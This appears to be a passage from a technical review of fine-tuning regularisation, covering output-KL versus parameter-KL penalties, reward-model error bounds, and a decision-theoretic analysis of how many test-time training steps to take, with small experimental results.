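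The output penalty also helps keep responses close to those in the reward model's training data, where the reward model is most reliable. Tang and colleagues bound the effect of the reward model's errors by its root-mean-square error on those data times a factor that grows as responses move away from the training responses. If the training responses came from the reference model and the prompts have the same distribution, an output KL of 4 nats makes this factor at least 7.4. The theorem does not yield a certificate, because the root-mean-square error depends on people's true preferences, which developers usually can't observe.

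When the weights change only slightly, the penalties on output KL and parameter KL can be nearly equal. If the weights change by Δ and F is the Fisher information matrix, the output KL is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses this approximation without the ½. *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives both the prior and the posterior the covariance F⁻¹, which makes the parameter KL exactly ½ΔᵀFΔ. Fisher weighting therefore makes Meta-LoRA's penalty on weight changes more like a penalty on output changes.

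The penalties can still have different effects in practice. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) compared them on LoRA adapters that taught a model a new image style. With the output penalty, the weights changed by 1.57%, about as much as with no penalty. A simple penalty on the weights reduced the change to 0.60%. The model learned the style best with the output penalty, though each method had only one training run.

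### How far to adapt at test time

A learner can also stay near its starting point by stopping early. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (Wakayama, 2026) analyses how many gradient steps a model should take when it adapts separately to each prompt using the labelled examples in it. The analysis uses squared error and replaces the network with a linear approximation around its pretrained weights.

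In this approximation, T steps correct a fraction 1 − (1 − a)^T of the model's error on the prompt's examples in a given direction, where a depends on the step size and on how strongly the adjustable weights affect that direction. If a = 0.1, five steps correct 41% of the error and 20 steps correct 88%. Wakayama shows that the result is the mean of a Bayesian posterior under a Gaussian prior, and more steps amount to a wider prior. Five-step methods such as plain Meta-LoRA are therefore pulled towards their starting point even without a penalty.

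The best number of steps depends on the noise in the labels. If the noise has the same variance as the real error, the model should correct half of the observed error, which takes about seven steps at a = 0.1. If the noise variance is a ninth as large, the model should correct 90%, which takes about 22 steps. Continuing indefinitely fits the noise as well. The 1/n rule treats two prompts with ten examples each the same, even if one has much noisier labels.

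Wakayama suggests choosing T by its evidence, the probability of the observed errors averaged over the prior that T implies. A PAC-Bayes theorem supports this choice, but its prior is uniform over a list of candidate values of T, so the KL divergence is the logarithm of the list's length, however far the weights move. The theorem assumes Gaussian errors and limits how misleading the evidence score can be. Wakayama states that the theorem does not guarantee the best prediction for the user's query.

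In a small experiment, the language model distilgpt2 had to infer from ten examples which number to add to a digit. In some tasks, each label had a 55% chance of being replaced by a random digit. Over 2,000 tasks, the mean squared error was 0.0747 without adaptation, 0.0734 with eight adaptation steps on every task, and 0.0719 when the number of steps was selected using the evidence. This selection tended to give noisy prompts fewer steps. The improvements are statistically significant but small. For comparison, always answering with the middle of the range would give an error of about 0.102.
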